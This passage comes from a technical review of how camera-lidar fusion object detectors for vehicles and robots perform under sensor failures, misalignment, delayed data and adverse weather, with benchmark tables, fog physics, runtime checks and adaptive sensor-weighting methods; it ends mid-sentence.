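TransFusion did best when cameras failed and worst when the lidar lost beams, because it relies on the lidar for its starting points for detecting objects. With only four beams, the lidar no longer gives it a starting point for many people.

DeepInteraction exchanges information between its image and lidar branches early and gives both equal weight. Damage to either sensor's data therefore spreads to the other branch before the detector has formed an independent estimate from each. Dropped camera frames lowered its score by 16%, compared with less than 5% for the other four detectors.

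### Why tests of misalignment disagree

In MultiCorrupt, misalignment lowered the detectors' NDS by between a fifth and a third, although it affected only 40% of the data on average. When Yu and colleagues rotated each camera's calibration by 1° to 5°, TransFusion's mAP fell only from 66.9% to 66.5%. In Dong and colleagues' misalignment tests, BEVFusion's mAP barely changed on nuScenes, but on KITTI the fused detector Focals Conv's average precision for cars fell from 85.9% to 43.0%.

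The most likely explanation is that the effect of misalignment depends on which sensor moved. In *FlowCalib*, Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026) tested four fused detectors with either the lidar or the cameras rotated by 3°. Scores fell sharply when they rotated the lidar and hardly at all when they rotated the cameras. The lidar largely determines where the detectors place their boxes, so rotating it rotates the boxes too. At 50 m, a 3° error displaces a box by 2.6 m, which is a miss at three of the four matching distances used in nuScenes.

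This explanation does not account for the KITTI result, which probably depends more on the detectors' design. Both fused detectors in that test attach image features to individual laser points, so they need an exact match between point and pixel.

A small loss in such a test is therefore weak evidence that a detector tolerates misalignment. *MambaFusion* reports that a detector keeps 96.7% of its clean performance at 0.5° of drift, or 98.1% with a module that realigns the features, but the experiment rotated only the cameras. The same drift in the lidar could reduce performance much more.

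### Late data and errors in the machine's own position

MultiCorrupt simulates "temporal misalignment" by freezing frames, which repeats old data, rather than by adding a measured delay. Yu and colleagues also froze frames, because on real vehicles a failed connection or an overloaded cable can leave one sensor's data stuck for more than a minute. The drop in accuracy grew in proportion to the share of stuck frames. TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9% to 33.4% with half the lidar frames stuck, but only to 65.9% with half the camera frames stuck.

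*AsyncBEV* (2026) tests true delays by keeping the camera on time and making the lidar up to half a second late. CMT tolerates missing data, but its accuracy fell sharply when the lidar data was late. A plausible reason is that a late scan is complete and looks normal. Further training on out-of-step data helped both CMT and a second detector, UniBEV, but by different amounts.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies delays that an attacker causes, but an accidental delay of the same length would affect a detector just as much. In the worst case, delaying the lidar by one frame cut mAP by 88.5%. Tracking depended more on the camera, and delaying the camera by three frames cut tracking accuracy by 73%.

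The broadest of these benchmarks found its largest losses in a related fault. Dong and colleagues defined 27 corruptions in five groups (weather, sensor, motion, object and alignment), gave each five severities, and tested 24 detectors across three driving datasets. Motion-related corruptions did the most damage, chiefly because of one that adds small random errors to the vehicle's estimate of its own position and heading:

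| Detector | Sensors | Clean mAP | With errors in the vehicle's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | lidar | 59.3% | 11.0% |
| TransFusion | both | 66.4% | 9.0% |
| BEVFusion | both | 68.5% | 27.6% |
| FUTR3D | both | 64.2% | 31.9% |

If the estimated position is wrong, lidar points measured on a stationary person at different moments no longer line up, and the person appears smeared. FUTR3D lost the least accuracy from these position errors but the most from camera noise, which suggests that it relies more on images. By contrast, motion blur in the images lowered BEVFusion's mAP only to 64.7%. Dong and colleagues added the position errors artificially, so the results show how sensitive the detectors are to such errors but not how often a real vehicle makes them.

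### Losing points, objects or a whole sensor

Kumar and colleagues tested how BEVFusion copes with partial loss, without retraining it. They took dirt patterns from real soiled lenses and blurred the matching areas of each image, which lowered mAP from 68.5% to 65.7%. Separately, they deleted lidar points at random:

| Lidar points removed | 0% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, lidar alone | 64.7% | 62.6% | 56.9% | 48.1% | 34.1% |
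| mAP, lidar and clean camera | 68.5% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 59.1% | 50.1% |

The camera's contribution grew from 4 points to 16 as the lidar data became sparser, as it should in a redundant system. Kumar and colleagues also conclude that the detector relies more on lidar than on the camera. Other experiments support this conclusion, but the comparison here is uneven because it compares partly blurred images with the loss of nine-tenths of the laser points.

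This experiment deletes lidar points at random to simulate fog or rain, but this thins the points evenly at all distances, whereas fog weakens distant returns most. Deleting 90% of the points is also less severe than it sounds, because a nuScenes detector may combine ten scans. A person 30 m away then still has an average of four to nine points, as many as in one undamaged scan.

Losing every point on an object is far worse. Yu and colleagues show a rainy scene from a commercial self-driving system in which a white car has a normal set of lidar points and the black car beside it has almost none. They attribute such gaps to dark or poorly reflecting surfaces, the angle of the beam, or a film of water. To simulate the problem, they gave each object a 50% chance of losing all its points and left the images unchanged. TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9% to 34.6%, so it detected very few of the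 objects that had lost their points, even though they were still in the images.

When Yu and colleagues kept only the lidar points in a 120-degree sector, a third of the full circle, TransFusion retained 30% of its mAP. With half the circle, it retained 44%. The cameras contributed almost nothing outside the lidar's view. With no lidar points, TransFusion and the two other fused detectors in this test scored zero.

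Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, found that BEVFusion also produced nothing useful without lidar. But the same design scores 35.6% when its developers train it on cameras alone. The images contain enough information to find many objects, but a network always trained with lidar data does not learn to find them without it.

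Xie, Kong and colleagues then restored a 90-degree sector of lidar in front of the vehicle. BEVFusion's mAP was 7.9%, about a ninth of its clean value, but its NDS was 33.4%, nearly half of its clean value. NDS falls more slowly because half of it is calculated only from the objects that the detector finds. The percentages in MultiCorrupt are shares of NDS, so they too can understate how many objects a detector loses.

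Blank camera images did less harm, lowering BEVFusion's mAP to 62.5%, but a version trained on lidar alone scored 64.7%. Yu and colleagues argue that when one sensor fails, a fused detector should never do worse than a detector that uses only the remaining sensor. BEVFusion does not meet that standard with either sensor missing.

### Two faults at once

Most of these experiments introduce one fault at a time, but a single event, such as a collision or a power cut, can disable both sensors at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose each sensor is out for one hour in 1,000. If the faults were independent, both would be out at the same time for one hour in a million. A shared power supply that fails for one hour in 10,000 would make simultaneous outages about 100 times as common.

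Hao, Liu and colleagues, in *MSC-Bench*, tested six fused detectors on 16 corruptions of nuScenes, six of which pair a camera fault with a lidar fault. These are some of the shares of clean NDS that the detectors kept:

| Fault | CMT | IS-Fusion | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, four or five of six cameras dead | 71.7% | 69.2% | 71.5% |
| Lidar loses 8, 16 or 20 beams | 65.2% | 47.4% | 39.8% |
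| Both of these | 47.7% | 38.1% | 37.9% |
| Incomplete lidar echoes | 73.8% | 62.6% | 53.5% |
| Dead cameras and incomplete echoes | 58.9% | 51.8% | 51.6% |

Paired faults reduced performance more than either fault alone, but no more than their separate effects would predict. Multiplying the share of performance CMT kept with dead cameras by the share it kept with lost lidar beams gives 46.7%, close to the 47.7% that Hao and colleagues measured with both faults together.

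The exact figures may be unreliable. BEVFusion's scores for the three lidar faults are almost identical with and without a camera fault, which suggests that the camera fault had no effect on those runs. The camera results also conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, who found that TransFusion kept 98% of its NDS with only the front camera working.

Hao and colleagues conclude from *MSC-Bench* that a good clean score does not predict robustness. Of the six detectors they tested, IS-Fusion had the best clean NDS, 74.0%, but on average it kept less of that score under corruption than CMT did. Dong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, probably because they compared detectors whose clean mAP on nuScenes ranged from 23% to 68%. Detectors that start with such a large lead usually still rank higher under corruption. The six in *MSC-Bench* had clean NDS within five points of each other,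 so their ranking can easily change.

### Checks while the machine is running

A dead sensor is the easiest fault to detect. Software can raise an alarm when data packets stop, when an image goes uniformly black, or when the number of laser points suddenly drops. Electronic noise normally makes two raw images differ slightly even when nothing moves, so identical successive images suggest a frozen camera. Software can also compare each frame's timestamp with the current time, which catches both frozen cameras and late data unless the clock is wrong or a faulty component puts new timestamps on old frames.

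*Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025) describes the usual ways to handle late data and their drawbacks. Synchronising the sensors in hardware is expensive and often impractical, waiting for the late sensor delays everything that depends on the detector, and dropping its data loses information. If the late sensor is the lidar, dropping its data would leave several of the fused detectors above with no detections, so the machine would need a separate camera detector to fall back on.

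A shifted sensor is harder to find because its data still looks normal. One method projects the laser points into the image and checks whether jumps in distance line up with visible edges. Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (*Cal or No Cal?*, 2025) trained a network to judge the match directly. Each check takes 26.5 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. On KITTI recordings with artificial errors, the network caught 98% of rotations between 0.5° and 1° and raised no false alarms.

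That result is good, but the test left out the hardest cases. In the training data, rotations of up to 0.3° count as calibrated, although a 0.3° rotation moves a point by 26 cm at 50 m, about half a person's width. Errors between 0.3° and 0.5° appear in neither the training nor the test data. The false-alarm test used rotations of no more than 0.1°. When the error was in the camera's internal settings, such as its focal length, the network detected it in only 88% to 93% of cases.

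A check that compares the two sensors cannot show which one has moved. Automatic recalibration usually adjusts the lidar to fit the camera, which makes the error worse if the camera was the one that moved. If both sensors are mounted on one bracket and it bends, they stay aligned with each other, but every bounding box is in the wrong place.

The FlowCalib method, from Tahiraj and colleagues, checks the lidar against the vehicle's motion instead. When a vehicle drives straight ahead, stationary objects should appear to move straight back, but a rotated lidar makes them appear to drift to one side. On nuScenes the method was right 81% of the time. It caught 96% of purely sideways rotations but only 25% of purely up-and-down tilts, and it wrongly flagged 26% of correctly aligned samples. The experiment also removed moving objects using human annotations, which a working vehicle would not have.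 The method works only while the vehicle is moving.

None of these checks is designed to flag the black car in the rain. A lidar can be running, correctly aligned and on time, and return a normal number of points overall but almost none from one object.

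## Fog, rain, snow, smoke, dust and darkness

Particles in fog, smoke, dust, rain and snow can cause errors even in a lidar that is working perfectly. They absorb light or scatter it out of its path, and this loss, called attenuation, can make the lidar miss a car. They also scatter light back to the sensor, and this backscatter can register as an object that is not there.

### What fog does to each signal

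In even fog, a beam keeps a share exp(−αR) of its strength after R metres, where α expresses how quickly the fog removes light. Weather reports give the visibility V instead, the distance over which a beam falls to 5% of its strength. Because exp(−3) is about 0.05, the conversion is simple:

α ≈ 3 / V

A camera in daylight needs contrast between a person and the background. Fog dims the light from both and also scatters daylight into the lens, which pushes the whole image towards the same grey. The contrast left at distance R is

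contrast = contrast in clear air × exp(−αR)

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, and its reflection also spreads out on the way back:

signal ∝ reflectivity × exp(−2αR) / R²

At a visibility of 50 m, α is 0.06 per metre, which gives these values:

| Distance | Image contrast left | Laser signal left, before the loss with distance | Laser signal compared with the same object at 10 m in clear air |
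|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 m | 30% | 9% | 2.3% |
| 30 m | 17% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |

A jacket that differs from the wall behind it by 100 brightness levels in clear air still differs by 5 levels at 50 m in this fog, and software may be able to use that difference. The laser return from the same jacket at 50 m in this fog is a ten-thousandth of its strength at 10 m on a clear day.

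The formulas assume that the fog is equally dense everywhere, that the light has a single wavelength, and that light scatters only once. *Lidar System Model for Use With Path Obscurants and Experimental Validation* (Giles, Bankman and colleagues, 2008) treats the single-scattering assumption as safe while αR is below 0.8, which covers the first 13 m at a visibility of 50 m. Farther out, some light reaches the sensor after scattering several times, so the formulas overstate the loss. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that simulations that describe fog by visibility alone overestimate detection accuracy, compared with simulations that model droplet sizes.

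### False points close to the sensor

Backscatter is strongest close to the sensor, because light returning from there has lost little of its intensity to fog or distance. Giles and colleagues measured the effect in a chamber of military fog-oil smoke, using a short-range 905 nm lidar and a grey target 2.4 to 4.3 m away. In light smoke, with a visibility of roughly 42 m, the lidar received two distinct returns, one from the smoke and one from the target. In medium smoke (17 m), the smoke's return was larger than the target's. In heavy smoke (8 m), the target's return disappeared at every distance.

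Attenuation alone would have left about 18% of the signal at 2.4 m in the heavy smoke. Backscatter therefore probably caused much of the degradation, because the smoke's return masked the target's. Giles and colleagues warn that software with a simple signal threshold could report the smoke as a target.

An ordinary lidar makes this worse because it usually reports only the strongest one, two or three reflections along each ray and discards the rest. *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) recorded the whole returning signal in patchy artificial fog in a car park, with vehicles 10 to 20 m away. In the hardest condition, reflections from the vehicles kept less than 40% of their clear-air strength. The vehicle's reflection was the strongest on only 11.6% of rays and among the three strongest on 34.9%. When 40% to 70% of the strength remained, it was the strongest on only 26.4%. In the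 hardest condition, an ordinary lidar would therefore have missed most of the vehicle's surface, even where light reflected from it still reached the sensor.

### How far a lidar reaches in fog

A fog chamber lets researchers hold visibility steady and repeat a test. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2018) tested four 905 nm automotive lidars in a 30 m chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, for *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*. Once visibility fell below 40 m, none of the lidars could detect a panel of 90% reflectivity 25 m or more away.

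The simple formula predicts nearly the same limit. One of the tested models, the Velodyne HDL-64, has a clear-air range of 120 m for a bright surface (80% reflectivity) and 50 m for a dark one (10%). At a visibility of 40 m, the formula gives about 22 m and 16 m. The chamber results may overstate the lidar's range, because the panels were wet and faced the lidar, so they acted partly as mirrors and sent extra light straight back.

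Adjusting the lidar helped only a little. Using several reflections per ray and changing the noise threshold extended the range by a few metres. More laser power also helped, but the lidar's automatic control set the power to level 5 of 7 on average. Bijelic and colleagues suspect that strong returns from nearby fog caused it to turn the power down.

Another option is a longer wavelength. *Automotive LiDAR performance verification in fog and rain* (Kutila, Pyykönen and colleagues, 2018) compared a 905 nm lidar with an experimental 1,550 nm one in the same chamber, with both pointed at the same target while visibility varied between 50 and 10 m. Reflected energy fell at a similar rate for both, so the longer wavelength did not pass through fog any better. Its advantage is that eye-safety rules allow about 20 times more power.

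Extra laser power extends range much less in fog than in clear air. By the formula, 20 times the power would extend the bright-surface range from 120 m to about 540 m on a clear day, but only from 22 m to 36 m at a visibility of 40 m. It would also make the backscatter 20 times stronger.

*Impact of Fog Particles on 1.55 μm Automotive LiDAR Sensor Performance* (Zhan and Northrop, 2021) reports that a 1,550 nm lidar could still measure its target at a visibility of less than 6 m. Target distance could explain why it worked when the 905 nm lidars failed. At a visibility of 6 m, a target 3 m away returns 5% of its clear-air signal, whereas one 10 m away returns less than 0.01%. Success at very low visibility in an enclosed chamber is therefore weak evidence of useful range on a road.

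Rain does less harm than fog. Kutila and colleagues also recorded how much of a pedestrian target, 12 m away, two 905 nm lidars and a short-range 24 GHz radar could measure:

| Condition | Velodyne lidar | Ibeo lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% of points | 90–100% | nothing |
| Rain, 33 mm an hour | 70% | 90–100% | nothing |
| Rain, 55 mm an hour | 70% | 70% | nothing |
| Fog, visibility 40 m | on and off | on and off | nothing |
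| Fog, visibility 15 m | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The French standard classes rain as strong from 7.5 mm an hour, and even the lighter of the two rains was far above that. The radar detected a traffic sign 20 m away in every condition but never detected the pedestrian. In the densest fog, none of the three sensors detected the pedestrian 12 m away.

### Dust and smoke around working machines

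A lidar can miss an object behind dust in one reflection but still measure it in a later one. *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) describes tests with large self-driving dump trucks. Nearby dust dominated the point cloud when the lidar recorded the strongest reflection on each ray, but the ground and the objects behind the dust reappeared when it recorded the last one. In the fog-chamber test, the last reflections also matched the clear scene better than the strongest ones did, although they did not noticeably extend the maximum range.

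The trucks' software then removes the remaining dust by deleting faint points that do not belong to the ground. In one recording, traffic cones and a mannequin behind a dense dust cloud returned signals strong enough to pass this filter. The filter might delete a person in dark clothing farther away, and Otsuki and colleagues do not report miss rates. It also needs a separate threshold for each lidar model, because manufacturers scale intensity differently.

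*AVD* (2026) tested the lidar of a remotely operated wheelchair at short range and reports much milder effects. The lidar kept 95.9% of its usual number of valid returns in mist and 92.6% in dust, but only 76.6% when something partly covered its window. The short range explains part of the milder effects. A count of valid returns can also be misleading, since a reflection from dust may count as valid even though it gives the wrong distance.

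Dense smoke has completely stopped lidar from working on several ground robots. In *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) drove a robot with a 16-beam lidar, radars and motion sensors through smoke-filled tunnels. The robot estimated its position by comparing successive lidar scans. On one route the scans kept arriving but deteriorated, and the lidar-based position drifted about 18 km from the position estimated by switching to radar. On the other route, new scans stopped arriving after about 90 seconds. The researchers had no independent record of the robot's true position, but a drift of 18 km inside a tunnel is clearly an error.

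Smoke also degraded lidar in outdoor tests. In *AF-RLIO* (2025), lidar-only positioning failed as soon as a robot entered dense artificial smoke, and the lidar performed poorly even where the smoke did not fully block its view. In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026), chemical smoke filling a 20 × 20 m area severely degraded the lidar data but did not affect the radar data.

The robots in these tests were navigating rather than detecting people, so the tests give no miss rate. Dong and colleagues found that errors in a machine's estimated position sharply reduce the accuracy of detectors that combine several scans, so the tests are still relevant to detection.

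### Fog and snow on real roads

The most direct evidence on detection in fog comes from a dataset known as Seeing Through Fog. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December. They trained detectors on clear weather only and then tested them on the rest. These are average precisions for cars, at the easiest of three difficulty levels:

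| Sensors | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog (visibility below 100 m) | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 85.4% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 84.3% |
| Lidar | 73.5% | 68.4% | 29.0% | 67.5% |
| Camera, lidar, radar and gated camera, merged late | 87.7% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 85.5% |

In dense fog, the lidar detector's score fell by more than half, as expected from the physics. The fused detector did worse than the camera alone because it had learned in clear weather to rely on agreement between its sensors. An adaptive design by the same team avoided most of this loss.

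Fog may impair cameras even though the camera's score held steady. Bijelic and colleagues point out that scenes differ between weather types, and that when fewer cars are on the road, fewer are hidden behind others. Fog data is also hard to label, and failing to detect a car that no annotator could see would not count as a miss. The table covers only cars, so it gives no direct evidence about people.

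Dense fog is also rare, which makes it hard to test in. Bijelic and colleagues cite estimates that thick fog occurs in 0.01% of typical driving in North America, and that visibility falls below 50 m at most 15 times a year even in foggy regions. Their two winter campaigns produced about 1,000 labelled frames of dense fog.

K-Radar, a South Korean dataset of 35,000 frames, adds snow and sleet. Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022), in *K-Radar*, compared a lidar detector with a radar detector of similar structure. These are their average precisions for 3D boxes around ordinary cars, with a lenient overlap requirement of 30%:

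| Sensor | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 52.3% | 42.2% | 44.5% | 22.7% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Radar | 49.9% | 52.8% | 42.0% | 41.5% | 50.6% | 44.5% |

Ice and snow on the sensor, rather than precipitation in the air, caused much of the lidar's loss of points in sleet and heavy snow. Sleet froze on the lidar's cover. After five minutes of driving in heavy snow, snow had built up on the front camera, the lidar and the radar, but the radar's waves passed through it. The lidar kept more of its points in light snow, which hardly settled on it, and in rain, which slid off.

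The labelling method may have inflated the radar's scores in bad weather. Annotators normally drew boxes on the lidar point cloud, but when lidar points were missing they used the radar image, helped by a dashboard camera. Objects that the radar also missed were therefore less likely to be labelled. The radar's higher score in fog must come from easier scenes, since fog does not improve radar.

### What degrades both sensors at once

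Darkness is the clearest case of one sensor making up for the other. A camera depends on daylight, street lamps or headlights, while a lidar emits its own light and works equally well at night. A low sun can saturate part of a camera image but affects a lidar much less, because the lidar's receiver admits only a narrow band of wavelengths. This helps explain why fused detectors, which rely heavily on lidar, lost so little accuracy to darkness and overexposure in MultiCorrupt.

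Particles in the air degrade both camera and lidar data because they scatter visible and near-infrared light. Dirt on the sensors is worse, since it can block both completely.

| Condition | Effect on the camera | Effect on the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | severe where there is no artificial light | almost none |
| Glare | loses detail in bright parts of the image | small |
| Rain | drops on the lens blur the image | moderate loss, with gaps on wet surfaces |
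| Fog and smoke | contrast fades with distance | false near points, and far objects disappear sooner than in the image |
| Dust | hides what is behind it | false near points, though later reflections may recover objects |
| Sleet and heavy snow | snow covers the lens | ice or snow covers the window |
| Mud | blocks the lens | blocks the window |

A film of water makes a rough surface reflect lidar pulses more like a mirror. If the surface faces the lidar, the return may get stronger, as it probably did for the wet panels in the fog chamber, but if it slopes away, most of the pulse reflects in another direction. A wet car or stretch of road can therefore return few points even when the air is clear.

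Combinations of these conditions remove the advantage that one sensor would have had. In fog at night, the camera has no daylight and the fog scatters the lidar's pulses. Dust raised by a vehicle can hide a person from both sensors at once, then settle on both sensors' windows. Fusion helps in darkness or glare, but a tester cannot count the camera and the lidar as two independent chances of finding someone in smoke.

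### What simulated weather leaves out

Because real fog is rare and changes quickly, researchers often add it to clear recordings. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, do this for both sensors from a single visibility value. For the camera, software estimates the distance to every pixel and blends the pixel's colour with the colour of the fog:

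foggy pixel = clear pixel × exp(−αR) + fog colour × (1 − exp(−αR))

For each lidar point, the software calculates a weakened return from the object and a return from the fog in front of it, then keeps the stronger. If the fog's return is stronger, the point moves closer to the sensor. Mohamed and Huang note that there is a standard method for simulating fog on images but not on point clouds.

The main advantage of simulation is that researchers can control the conditions. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) tests detectors at simulated visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m. It explains that real datasets cannot support such a comparison because they typically do not record visibility. K-Radar, for example, defines fog as weather in which distant objects are dimly visible.

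The word "fog" can cover very different conditions. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested L4DR, a detector that combines lidar and radar, in real and simulated fog. Its bird's-eye-view average precision was 81.3% in K-Radar's real fog, even though its training had included no fog, but 35.1% in heavy simulated fog after training on light simulated fog. The training sets differed, but a gap this large suggests that the real fog was much thinner or the scenes much easier. A test in real fog can therefore be less demanding than one in simulated fog.

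Simulation leaves out several things that matter in the measurements above:

- Real fog and smoke are patchy. Ikeda and colleagues criticise earlier lidar simulations for applying the same fog to every ray, when a single dense patch can hide part of a vehicle and leave the rest exposed.
- Light can scatter off the fog, strike an object and then return, which simple models ignore.
- A lidar may lower its power or discard weak reflections, and software that starts from a finished point cloud cannot recover what a different setting would have recorded.
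- Snow, ice and mud collect on the sensors. A simulation of falling snow alone would miss a main cause of the lidar's losses in K-Radar.
- People and traffic behave differently in bad weather, and surfaces get wet.

How realistic a simulation looks is a poor guide to how useful it is. People preferred Mohamed and Huang's foggy images to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons. But camera detectors trained on simulated fog and then adapted to real fog with standard settings did worse than detectors trained on real fog alone. With a learning rate ten times higher, they did better, but by at most 1.2 points of mAP. For lidar, *WeatherGen* (2025) found that simulated snow differed more from the real point clouds in Seeing Through Fog than snow produced by a generative model did.

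Li and colleagues also tested how well simulated training prepares a detector, L4DR, for real weather. After training on clear scenes and light simulated fog, snow and wet ground, L4DR scored 67.9% in real normal weather and averaged 56.1% over six real adverse conditions. A version trained on real data from normal weather and light snow scored 71.6% in normal weather but 30.6% in heavy snow, so good results in light snow are poor evidence of how a detector will perform in heavy snow. Simulation is most useful for finding weaknesses that testers then check outdoors.

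### What radar, gated and thermal cameras add

Radar is the sensor most commonly added to cameras and lidar because its waves, about 4 mm long in the K-Radar dataset, pass around droplets that scatter light. It also measures speed directly. Newer "4D" radar measures height as well as distance, direction and speed, and Paek and colleagues found that using height raised 3D average precision from 40.1% to 47.4%.

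Radar's main drawback is its low resolution. The radar used for the K-Radar dataset separates directions 1° apart, which is 87 cm at 50 m, wider than a person. One of the dataset's lidars measures every 0.18° horizontally, or 16 cm at the same distance. Strong reflections from metal can also dominate the radar signal. On cars, much of the signal came from the wheels. In Seeing Through Fog, a detector that used only radar scored between 10% and 17% for the easiest cars, although the radar was an older type limited to 100 measured targets. K-Radar's full radar data for 35,000 frames takes up about 12 terabytes, compared with 0.6 terabytes for the lidar, and covers only the area in front of the vehicle.

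A gated camera removes much of the backscatter by lighting the scene with a short laser flash and opening its shutter after a set delay. Light takes 133 billionths of a second to reach an object 20 m away and return, so a shutter that opens after that excludes most of the light scattered back by fog in the first 20 m. The camera can also estimate distance, though less accurately than a lidar, by taking several images with different delays.

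The gated camera in Seeing Through Fog has a resolution of 1,280 × 720 pixels, far finer than a radar's, but it records no colour and needs its own laser and precise timing. Its detector's score for the easiest cars fell only slightly, from 77.1% in clear weather to 75.2% in dense fog, but the ordinary camera still scored higher in the same fog, at 87.9%. The gated camera should be more useful at night because it does not depend on daylight.

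A thermal camera records heat, so it works in complete darkness and can distinguish a warm body from a cool background. It does not measure distance, and the one in *Seeing Through Fog* has only 640 × 480 pixels, about a sixth as many as the ordinary camera. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) describes a system for smoke that uses radar distances to correct depth estimates from thermal images. This pairing can work where both camera and lidar fail, but the system has to match the coarse radar points to the right pixels, so calibration is again a problem.

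A lidar that keeps its full returning signal could recover some objects without an additional sensor, but it produces much more data. Ikeda and colleagues' lidar divides each of 204,800 rays into 700 time steps, which gives about 143 million values per frame. Most commercial lidars process the signal internally and output only the points. Ikeda and colleagues have not yet reported whether a detector finds more vehicles with the full signal.

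## Deciding which sensor to trust

Adding a sensor helps only if the software gives its data the right weight. In many fusion designs, the detector learns one way of combining camera and lidar features during training and uses it in both fog and sunshine. Researchers have tried several ways to make the combination depend on data quality. Their published tests use recordings from road vehicles, often with simulated weather.

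### How a bad input damages a good one

The simplest way to combine features is to add them:

F_fused = F_lidar + F_camera

*Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost all fused detectors do this. BEVFusion instead joins the two sets of features end to end, but its next layer multiplies each set by fixed weights and adds the results, so the effect is similar.

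Suppose one feature measures the evidence for a person from 0 to 1 in each sensor, and later layers report a person when the two values sum to more than 1. In clear weather, a person produces 0.8 from the lidar and 0.7 from the camera, for a sum of 1.5. If fog reduces the camera's value to 0.1, the sum falls to 0.9 and the detector misses the person, even though the lidar still gives 0.8. Glare can cause the opposite error. If an empty patch of road produces 0.1 from the lidar and 0.95 from an overexposed image, the sum is 1.05 and the detector raises a false alarm.

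Huang and colleagues measured this kind of damage by adding simulated weather to one sensor's data and leaving the other's clean. These are average precisions for cars on KITTI in heavy fog:

| Detector | No fog | Fog in the images only | Fog in the lidar data only | Fog in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv | 87.9% | 82.9% | 85.1% | 76.9% |
| Focals Conv | 85.5% | 61.5% | 72.4% | 46.7% |
| VFF | 85.3% | 80.3% | 78.7% | 73.1% |
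| 3D-CVF | 78.9% | 75.7% | 69.7% | 69.4% |

Focals Conv lost 24 points when its images were foggy, even though its lidar data was perfect. Pang and colleagues measured 80.3% on KITTI for PV-RCNN, a detector that uses no camera, so Focals Conv would probably have done better without the images. Clean images barely helped 3D-CVF, a bird's-eye-view design, when its lidar data was foggy. It scored almost the same when both sensors had fog.

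### Training with missing inputs

One remedy is modality dropout, in which developers randomly withhold a sensor's data during training. Yan and colleagues used it to train CMT. In a typical scheme, developers withhold the camera data in a third of the samples, the lidar data in another third, and nothing in the rest.

This works well when a sensor is completely missing. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on nuScenes without any lidar data. BEVFusion again found almost nothing, but CMT scored 38.3% mAP, close to the 40.6% its camera-only version scored.

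But a missing sensor is an easy case, because its data is blank. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sensor can stay connected, synchronised and aligned while its data is badly degraded. The data then has its usual size and format but wrong values. Modality dropout teaches a network to manage without a sensor, but doesn't necessarily teach it when to disregard one.

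### A weight for each sensor

Huang and colleagues replaced the fixed sum with a weighted one:

F_fused = w · F_lidar + (1 − w) · F_camera

A small network computes a weight w, between 0 and 1, from the features. In simulated snow, the average weight shifted towards the camera in all four detectors, and in strong sunlight it shifted towards the lidar. In fog, it shifted towards the camera in two detectors and towards the lidar in the other two.

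This change raised Focals Conv's average score over eight weather conditions from 51.5% to 55.4%, and 3D-CVF's from 60.7% to 66.1%. Part of the improvement was not specific to bad weather, since 3D-CVF also gained 3.7 points on clean data. Even with the change, Focals Conv scored only 51.8% in heavy fog, far below its score on clean data.

Other designs apply the same idea more gradually or in more detail. *Semantic-Enhanced Bidirectional Multimodal Fusion for 3D Object Detection Under Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a detector that estimates a confidence for each sensor and adjusts how strongly each influences the other. The detector scored 66.2% mAP on nuScenes with simulated fog and 66.6% with simulated snow.

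*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* describes a detector that separates features either sensor can supply, such as an object's size and position, from those only one can supply. It feeds both kinds to three small networks called experts, one each for the camera, the lidar and the combination. Another small network, the router, weights the three outputs and adds them. The paper argues against keeping only the output with the highest weight, because the others may contain useful information.

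This detector was trained without corrupted data. With heavy simulated fog in both sensors, it scored 63.9% mAP, compared with 58.9% for BEVFusion. With heavy snow in both, it led by only 2 points (58.4% to 56.4%).

A sensor's reliability also varies within a frame. Cao and colleagues therefore computed separate camera and lidar reliabilities for every cell of the bird's-eye-view grid, based on how often a camera-only and a lidar-only detector had found objects in similar places. The weight of each sensor in a cell is proportional to

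exp(feature score) × reliability^λ

where the network learns λ, which controls the influence of the reliability estimate. With equal feature scores, λ = 1, a camera reliability of 0.4 and a lidar reliability of 0.8, the camera gets a third of the weight and the lidar two-thirds. Adding this step to four fused detectors raised mAP by up to 1.3 points.

An advantage of this map is that an engineer can inspect it before anyone uses the machine. However, it calculates reliability from distance, direction and the density of lidar points, none of which changes when mud covers a camera lens. The map therefore gives a blinded camera the same reliability as a clean one, and only the feature score can change to reflect the mud.

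### A reliability map for each image

In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) estimate the camera's reliability from the image itself, at every position in the camera's feature map. They added a camera to two detectors that already combined lidar with 4D radar, L4DR and 3D-LRF, and tested them on K-Radar data recorded in real weather.

Nobody has recorded the true reliability of each pixel, so RAF learns it indirectly:

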